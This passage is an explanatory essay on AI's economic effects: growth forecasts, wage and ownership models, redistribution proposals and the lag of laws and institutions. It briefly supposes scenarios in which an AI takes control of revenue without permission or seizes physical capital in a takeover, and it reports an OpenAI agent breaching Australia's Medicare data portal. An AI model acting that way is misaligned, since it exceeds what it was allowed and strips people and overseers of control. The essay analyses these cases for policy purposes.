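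The slow path to 2075 depends on shaky historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year. Their main estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, this gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

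*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models several fields of innovation that contribute to one another. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This is consistent with the weak-link argument, in which bottlenecks limit output at any given level of automation but not how quickly that level rises.

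Bayesian Investor, a blogger, predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, arguing that AI now learns in a general way and that robots mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering. The evidence for physical tasks is thin. It relies on METR's finding, based mostly on software, that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and on the blogger's claim that this trend carries over to manual work.

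The blog makes a better point about which tasks are essential. Factories, power stations and data centres could multiply even if no robot ever cared well for a patient with dementia. But this alone would not make total income grow explosively. If people spent a growing share of their money on human care as factory goods became cheap, care would still hold down overall economic growth.

Even if machines did every task, inputs such as land and minerals would remain scarce because AI cannot create them. Nordhaus replies that technology can reduce the need for resources as fast as output rises. The energy needed for a computation, for example, has fallen roughly ten-trillionfold since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. But food, steel and houses cannot shrink the way circuits have. Limits on energy and materials would probably end explosive growth eventually, though perhaps only when output is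 far above today's level.

### Could checking AI's work be a weak link?

People might keep the task of checking that AI has done what they wanted. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this checking will become the main limit on growth. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of getting AI to do a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

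They think early adoption fits this pattern. Chat, images and short pieces of code spread first, and a person can judge each within seconds. A plan for a factory or a medical treatment may take years to evaluate.

In the harmonic-mean example, if checking made up 5 percent of all tasks and everything else became infinitely productive, output would rise 20-fold. It would rise 400-fold if every worker could also become a checker. Catalini and colleagues give reasons to expect an increase closer to 20-fold. Experts learn their trade through years of routine work, so a firm that gives this work to AI trains fewer people who can later check AI's work. Using one AI to check another may also create false confidence, because the two can share blind spots.

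The argument is theoretical, and it applies to some fields more than others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof completely, and tests catch many errors in software, so the need for checking should limit mathematics and software much less than medicine or law. Firms can also skip the checks. Catalini and colleagues expect many to do so, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output could then grow quickly despite the need for checking, while its real value to people lagged behind.

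### Why forecasts range from almost nothing to 30 percent a year

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Bazzichi and colleagues trace the low figure to his assumptions that firms can profitably give AI only a limited share of tasks, and that AI will save less on hard tasks than on the easy ones where most savings have been measured. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

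A single model can produce most of the range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, varies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. In the modest scenario, US output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32 percent higher, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios.

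Even the extreme scenario is not the start of an economic singularity. Its growth comes mainly from moving existing work to AI very quickly, and AI's help with research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. The model cannot produce a singularity, because physical tasks limit research and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. It also omits rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

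| Forecast | Growth | What AI is assumed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year extra | A limited share of tasks, with modest savings |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Take over tasks as machines have since 1950 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 | Improve machines everywhere as fast as computers |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15 percent a year by 2030 | Almost half of today's cognitive work |
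| Bayesian Investor | At least 30 percent a year by 2040 | Nearly all work that growth requires, including manual work |

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the gap to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual task, while most economists do not. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes it to weak links. Both explanations depend on the same assumption about how soon production will stop needing people. Someone who expects AI and robots to do every essential job by 2030 can accept the weak-link equations and still forecast explosive growth.

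Full automation would not make explosive growth certain either. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that growth models consistently predict it when AI can replace people in most or all tasks. But given near-complete automation, they still thought explosive growth this century was only about as likely as not, because the models have never been tested under such conditions. This caution seems right, since regulation or a shortage of some other input could limit growth in ways the past does not reveal.

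### Is there any sign of it yet?

Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year. He applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital exceeds one | Ambiguous, as it was close to one |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative |
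| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but a singularity is about a century away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | Positive, but a singularity is more than a century away |
| Productivity rises in industries that use information technology, even if statistics miss the gains in technology itself | Negative |

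Nordhaus's dates come from extending past trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If that share keeps rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Kapeliushnikov reports much the same results from the 2021 version of the paper, in which four tests were negative and two were ambiguous or weakly positive.

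The figures for 2026 do not show an explosion either. The government's revised estimate of November 25, 2026 put US growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI build-out both contributed to the upward revision. But this is the rate for a single quarter, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside makes anyone else more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Nordhaus used total factor productivity, so the levels are not comparable, but hourly output shows no sign of the acceleration his test requires.

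Capital's share of income looks more like what the singularity hypothesis predicts. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year labour's share falls below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible cause, and the share is still far above the roughly 20 percent that Nordhaus's threshold would leave for labour. Newer evidence on how easily capital can replace labour is less favourable to the hypothesis. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.4 to 0.5, well below one.

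Kapeliushnikov thinks there should be some warning before an explosion. British industry grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution had much effect on national output, and in 2025 he saw nothing comparable in any large sector. He also doubts that growth has been accelerating smoothly for thousands of years. The early data are fragmentary, and they fit a few sudden jumps, such as the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, at least as well. This weakens the case for extending a hyperbolic curve into the future, but it does not rule out AI causing another jump.

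The tests are much better at showing that an explosion has not begun than at predicting when one might. Nordhaus extends his trends in a straight line, which is a poor way to date an acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years as one in which people continue to do 3 percent of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes in the first economy and eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year in the second.

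## Who would earn and own what if AI did most of the work?

Rapid growth might not make most people richer, because the extra income could go mainly to the machines' owners. In economists' models, wages can rise, stagnate or collapse as AI takes over work, depending largely on whether automation outpaces investment in new machines. The models' results are more consistent for the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work. If AI can do every essential task, this share usually falls towards zero, and people's living standards depend on what they own and what governments give them.

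### How automation raises wages and then lowers them

Automation affects wages in three ways. It takes tasks away from people, who then compete for the work that remains. It makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks that machines cannot do. It may also create new kinds of work.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that new jobs will protect people for long. They divide jobs into very small operations, and at that level a new job mostly recombines old operations. For example, writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job, but it consists of choosing a goal, typing, reading the answer and judging it. An AI that could do all of these could also do the job.

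In their model, people can do every task and machines can do a growing share of them. One of their examples has ten units of capital for each worker, and a unit of capital does as much as a worker on any task that machines can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2. The model's equations then give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wages | Labour share |
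|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100 percent |
| 80 percent | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91 percent |
| 83 percent | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78 percent |
| 87 percent | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43 percent |
| 91 percent or more | 11 | 1 | 9 percent |

Wages rise almost sevenfold at first, because the weak links that hold back growth also make human work valuable. But as the whole workforce moves into the last few tasks that only people can do, each extra worker adds less. When machines can do 91 percent of tasks, some people go back to tasks that machines also do, where they can earn no more than a machine would. Wages fall by 85 percent while that share rises by only eight percentage points.

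### The race between automation and investment

The table is based on a fixed stock of machines. If the economy builds more of them, workers become scarce again relative to machines, and wages recover. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

In their simulations where some tasks always remain for people, faster automation makes wages grow faster if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows that growth. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep up with automation and wages collapse. These thresholds are only illustrative, since they depend on how quickly an economy can build machines. But Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share has halved about every 40 years, a decline of less than 2 percent a year, which is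 far below both thresholds.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year | They grow at about the same rate as output, roughly 2 percent a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
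| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In these simulations, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level, while the economy in the two scenarios with full automation ends up growing by 18 percent a year.

Scarce natural resources make things worse for workers. If an input that nobody can produce, such as minerals, receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even in the slowest scenario. But AI that speeds up research raises wages along with other incomes. Society could also support wages by reserving some jobs for people, such as priest or judge, or by slowing automation, although slowing it would reduce output by a growing fraction. Some workers could fare much better than others. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking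 group of "superstars" earns more and more while most of the workforce loses.

### Stable wages in a much larger economy

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more reassuring about the level of wages. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. The cost of replacing a worker then limits that worker's pay. If an AI needs $50 of computing power to do an hour of someone's work, no employer will pay more than $50 for the hour. Wages do not fall to zero, because the computing power that a worker saves has other uses. Catalini and colleagues make a similar prediction for any task whose results are easy to measure, however prestigious it is. They expect that people who check AI's work and accept liability for it will do better.

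Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their old level. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as before, they would produce as much as they used to. If their work added less than that to the AI economy, total output would rise when they left, so an efficient economy would already have moved them. In a competitive market, their wages must therefore be at least as high as before.

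Workers' share of income can almost vanish even if their total wages don't fall. If wages total 60 in an economy of 100, workers receive 60 percent of income. If the economy grew to 6,000 and wages stayed at 60, workers would receive 1 percent, and the owners of computing power would receive nearly all of the other 5,940. At 15 percent growth a year, an economy would take about 29 years to grow that much.

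The zone without AI is the weak point in the argument. Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land and energy, and total wages could then fall. His starting economy also has no computing power or other capital, so the workers can take everything they need with them. Real workers would have to pay for tools and buildings, which would cost more if AI had made capital much more profitable.

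His result is therefore compatible with the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. In their example, wages under full automation are 1, the same as in an economy where machines do nothing, so Restrepo's minimum holds. But workers in rich countries already use a great deal of machinery, so their wages are far above that minimum and could fall a long way before reaching it.

Individual workers' pay can fall even when total wages do not. Restrepo expects a gradual transition if computing power is the main limit on automation. If the main limit is the discovery of new algorithms, a profession's pay could drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people in that profession could do.

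The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues shows a milder version of this pattern by 2030. Despite the 32 percent gain in output, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. According to *The State of AI*, total wages are only half a percent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Pay is 11.5 percent lower in office and professional jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs. Overall unemployment is nearly 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

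### Who would own the machines?

Capital is spread much less equally than the ability to work, because people have only one brain each but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, illustrate this with US Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

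Growiec and colleagues ask who would gain under five scenarios, assuming governments do nothing. In the mildest scenario, AI remains a tool. AI companies' share of income rises for a while, but human thought remains essential and becomes the scarcer input, so inequality eventually falls back to about its earlier level. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, the result is similar, although inequality may stay high for longer.

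If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income falls to zero, and so does the share going to AI software. Software is easy to copy, so the scarce inputs are the computers and robots it runs on, and their owners eventually receive all the income. This conclusion depends on competition, because the model assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company that controlled the only good AI could charge much more.

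In the fourth scenario, the gains go to the AI itself. Companies might let an AI manage its own revenue because this helps them compete, or the AI might take control of it without permission. The AI would then invest the money in more computers and robots for its own purposes. Growth would accelerate, but people would own a shrinking share of the economy. Inequality among people might even fall, because nearly everyone would miss out on the growth. Income that an AI keeps affects a country's people in the same way as income that goes to foreign owners, so a country that rents its AI from abroad could have a similar problem much sooner.

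The fifth scenario is a takeover, in which AI ignores human property rights and seizes all physical capital. The AI would then decide how much income people received, if any, and redistribution policy would be irrelevant.

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Savings fund new machines, and part of those savings comes from wages, so automation that reduces wages could undermine its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study when automation stops depending on savings from wages. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be owned and expanded like capital. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from capital and artificial labour alone can maintain the machines and pay for further automation.

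Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital and artificial labour. Owners save 30 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent, so owners save 12 and workers save 6. If continued automation costs 15 a year, at least 3 must come from workers' savings. If automation then moves 20 from wages to owners and its annual cost rises to 17, owners save 18 and can pay the full cost themselves, although total output has not changed. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it reduces output, if it shifts enough income to owners.

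Breakaway does not always mean that wages collapse. In their main model, a larger stock of artificial labour reduces total wages only if it is a very close substitute for human labour. If physical capital receives a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour must exceed 3 for total wages to fall. Better AI tools can also make the remaining workers more productive.

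Jobs may disappear more slowly than tasks, because an employer still needs a person for any job with even one core task that AI can't do. If every job had ten core tasks and AI could do a random 90 percent of all tasks, about 65 percent of jobs would still need a person. At 99 percent of tasks, fewer than 10 percent would. Total wages could therefore shrink mainly because there were fewer jobs, while the remaining jobs paid as well as before or better.

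The model is purely theoretical and does not estimate how close any economy is to breakaway. It sorts savings by the type of income they come from, so a nurse's dividends count as owners' income. An economy could therefore break away even if everyone held shares and lived partly on dividends. But if a few people held most of the shares, most others would lose their importance as savers as well as workers.

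### Would redistribution work?

Redistribution would be easier to afford in a much richer economy. In the economy of 6,000, a 10 percent tax on the 5,940 that goes to owners would raise 594, almost six times the whole income of the old economy. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) notes that very fast growth could produce a lot of extra tax revenue to support workers. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says the central challenge is sharing the gains rather than stimulating growth. The hard part would be collecting the money and continuing to distribute it.

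A universal basic income would give everyone a regular payment with no conditions. Its effect on inequality depends mostly on who pays for it and whether it grows. Payments totalling 10 would be a tenth of income in the economy of 100, but less than 0.2 percent in the economy of 6,000. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour linking the payments to capital income and funding them with taxes on capital.

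Universal basic capital would instead give everyone part ownership of capital. One proposal would require large companies to transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund that everyone owned equally. The fund's payments would grow automatically as capital grew. But people could not be free to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Restrepo suggests that governments could similarly treat computing power as a public resource, like land.

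In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood propose relying first on consumption taxes as income from work declines. Such taxes can leave investment untaxed, but they fail if AI systems use a growing share of resources. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they suggest that governments may eventually need to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

Growiec and colleagues test these proposals against the first two situations below. The last column follows from their description of an economy that AI partly owns.

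| Proposal | People still do some essential tasks | AI does all essential tasks and people own it | AI owns a growing share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds a basic income | Narrows income gaps | Works if payments grow with capital income | Works only if the AI pays the tax |
| Universal basic capital | Narrows gaps in wealth and income | Works, and payments grow automatically | Shares out a shrinking part of the economy |
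| Consumption tax that funds a basic income | Narrows income gaps somewhat | Works less well than a capital tax | Misses whatever the AI reinvests |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Helps for a time | Has almost no effect in the long run | Has almost no effect in the long run |

The tax on AI software does badly because software earns a vanishing share of income in the model. The tax would work better than the table shows if a few companies kept their market power. Taxes on land and energy are harder to avoid, but natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today. Another proposal is to sell tradable permits to build robots and computing capacity, then share the revenue. Permits would be harder to evade than a tax on profits because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

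Universal basic capital seems the strongest of the proposals in theory, though none of them would survive a takeover. A capital tax can produce the same after-tax incomes, but it leaves ownership concentrated, and the owners can move their capital abroad or lobby to keep the payments low. Shared ownership would give people a claim that did not depend on each year's budget, which would matter if they lost political influence along with their economic usefulness. It also works as insurance, since it pays a lot only if capital earns a lot. But a government would still have to take the shares from someone or buy them, and owners could resist that too.

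### What the US figures show so far

As of September 2026, AI's effects on the US labour market were muted, according to Korinek and colleagues, even though its use had grown rapidly. They describe the evidence on starting pay in the occupations most exposed to AI as mixed.

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the real reason. Such counts also miss jobs that companies never created because of AI. The unemployment rate is also incomplete, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

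A falling labour share is not clear evidence of AI's effect either, because the share can fall for many other reasons, including higher profits in industries that hardly use AI. Figures that count only employees' pay and benefits leave out self-employed people's earnings, so they are not comparable with the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues start from.

None of these measures can show which scenario the economy is in. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects so far are consistent with both AI never mattering much and the very beginning of an extreme change. Their three scenarios barely differ through 2027, and even the middle one has unemployment of only 4.6 percent in 2030. Rising wages would not settle the question either, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages keep rising until machines can do 83 percent of tasks, then collapse soon afterwards.

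## Can laws, governments and schools keep up?

Publicly owned shares or taxes on capital would protect people only if governments introduced them in time. The first American laws on advanced AI took a year or two to pass and take effect, which is quick for legislation but long enough for several new AI models to appear. Institutions that kept to their present timetables would fall decades behind if technology advanced ten times as fast. They might do better, because AI could speed up some of their work and people usually take years to adopt a new technology, which would give institutions more time to respond.

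### An old problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn described institutional lag in 1922, calling it "cultural lag". He argued that machines and other material things usually change first, and that the laws, customs and organisations people use to live with them change later. Until they do, a society has rules made for conditions that no longer exist.

Ogburn's main example was accidents at work. When tools were simple and accidents few, it was tolerable that an injured worker had to sue his employer and prove negligence. Ogburn judged that American industry had outgrown this arrangement by 1870 at the latest, yet the states introduced automatic compensation only around 1915. He estimated that accidents killed roughly 300,000 male industrial workers between 1870 and 1910, and thought that earlier laws would have prevented many accidents. Germany had such a law in the 1880s, so technology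 alone does not determine how long a lag lasts. Most of the American delay came before the first state acted, and 42 of the 48 states had compensation laws within about a decade of that.

Schools and courts lagged too. A 1924 review of Ogburn's theory, *Social Change*, lists compulsory education, juvenile courts and child labour laws among the adjustments that followed the move from farming to industry. Ogburn expected such lags to pile up if technology kept accelerating, perhaps until a society changed many of its institutions at once in a revolution.

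*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* criticizes the idea of a lag as subjective. The start of a lag depends on when somebody thinks the law should have changed, and a factory owner in 1870 might have seen no lag.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that adapting sooner is hard because people can easily control a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he warned, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and organisations have by then adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it obstruct change.

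AI makes this dilemma worse, because its abilities improve from month to month while major laws take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful rule, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

### A century of change in a decade

The faster technology moves, the further laws, governments and schools could fall behind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

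In their model, with standard estimates for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, technology's long-run growth rate is 0.75 ÷ 2.4 times the growth rate of research effort. Adding 4 percent more researchers each year therefore yields progress of 1.25 percent a year. To make progress ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40 percent a year, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end.

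In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, which amounts to almost ten-million-fold growth in a decade. Their model then gives more than 300 years' worth of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the increase in research effort needed for a century of progress to 10,000-fold. The increase in the cautious scenario is still about a thousand times larger than that.

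This margin is less safe than it looks, because some research has to happen in sequence, and beyond a certain point additional researchers would just be waiting for the same results. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to 19.6 percent a year, while fitting a century of progress into a decade requires about 15 percent. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that once this is included, it is no longer clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade.

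To illustrate such a pace, one thought experiment squeezes the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In that timeline, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The United Nations, the World Bank and NATO all form within eight months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

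Progress would speed up unevenly, because people would still think, learn and negotiate at today's speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The table shows how much change, measured at the old pace, would occur during some familiar processes if technology moved ten times as fast.

| Process | Time it takes | Change at the old pace |
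|---|---|---|
| Public notice before a US drug regulator's advisory meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| Passing a law | 2 years | 20 years |
| A US president's term | 4 years | 40 years |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal (2021) to its last rules for high-risk systems (2028) | 7 years | 70 years |
| Schooling from age 5 to 18 | 13 years | 130 years |
| Ogburn's lag in accident compensation | 45 years | 450 years |

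Schools have the hardest task because educating a child takes years, while a parliament can pass an emergency law in a day. Researchers are also slow to gather evidence about teaching. Bengio and colleagues note that early contact with AI may shape children's skills and habits, and that it is difficult to tell a passing adjustment from a lasting change. By the time researchers had followed one group of pupils to adulthood, the AI those pupils had used would be obsolete. Adults who make important decisions have a similar problem, since they rely on knowledge that took years to acquire.

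### Why some defences speed up and others do not

AI could also help defenders. Chan and colleagues argue that in mainly digital fields, such as computer security, threats and remedies could both develop as fast as AI works. One AI finds a flaw in a program, another writes the repair, and the internet delivers it. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient.

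Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threat takes 90 days to design and 10 days to spread, while its remedy takes 20 days to design and 80 days to make and deliver. Each takes 100 days in total. If AI makes design ten times as fast for both, the threat takes 9 + 10 = 19 days and the remedy takes 2 + 80 = 82, which leaves the defenders 63 days behind.

Official procedure can cause delays. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Procedure also slows lawmaking. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but people still need time for hearings, votes and court challenges, and some of that time gives those affected a chance to object.

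Governments also have to notice a problem before they can respond. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers still pick and pack them. The workers keep their jobs, so employment statistics stay the same even though hours, pace and pay may be changing. Liu therefore separately measures how long an effect takes to become visible, how long institutions take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Liu does not count public statements as a response, which begins only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers real support.

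### How governments have done so far

Three American states now have laws on the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws discussed below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
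| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California needed two attempts to pass a law. A legislator introduced the first bill in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The law that followed took effect almost two years after the first bill.

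AI companies moved faster than New York's law. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their examples of language systems. By November 2026, before the law had taken effect, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in the year between the law's signing and its first day in effect.

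Some laws go out of date more slowly than that. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident applies to whatever model a company is running. Technical thresholds go out of date much faster. Bengio and colleagues point out that some rules depend on the computing power used to train a model, but developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when the model answers.

California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold still has duties under the law, but within a year of taking effect the definition excluded some of the most capable models.

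Lawmakers can also choose to delay rules, as they did in the European Union. The EU's AI Act has applied in general since August 2026, but Liu reports that amendments that year postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They were delayed by 16 months for some uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028.

International rules are further off. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His request does not yet count as a response by Liu's test. Even if countries meet the deadline, the framework will arrive four years after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

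In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments' ability to regulate it within ten years. Most wanted robust global rules but thought them much less likely. One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". The survey measures opinion, but the state laws and the EU's postponement also suggest that governments will struggle to keep up.

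Governments can also respond late because nobody has told them about an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". A reporting deadline like New York's 72 hours is a simple remedy for this kind of delay, provided that the company has noticed the incident and must also inform foreign governments.

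Defenders coped much better in October. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP released fixes on October 21. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) adds that information had leaked early and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

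Chan and colleagues would expect this in a digital field, and it is evidence against the idea that AI always favours attackers. But it is a single case, and the researchers who reported the flaws wanted them fixed. Chan and colleagues note that slow procedures inside organisations can delay defenders even in computer security, because a repair protects only the sites that install it.

### The case that institutions have time

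The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to matter in the way electricity and the internet did, and to spread over decades while people remain in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the making of useful products, the first use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. AI research can advance quickly while the later steps move only as fast as human organisations do. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because the large savings came only after owners had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although the technology accounted for only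 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators demand better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much future work to consist of supervising AI. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because this would concentrate power.

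If they are right, the table of timetables is misleading. A law that takes two years would arrive after the newest model but before the changes that model eventually brings to hospitals, schools and offices. AI's small effects on jobs and productivity so far support this view.

The unusually fast spread of AI does little to weaken this argument, because opening a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a firm around it. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week, although they put use below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

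A better reply is that some harms can happen before AI is widely adopted. Australia's government did not have to adopt OpenAI's agent for the agent to enter its portal. One group with a dangerous virus could start an epidemic, however cautiously hospitals used AI. AI companies can also use their own models almost immediately, so the usual delays in adoption would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside those companies.

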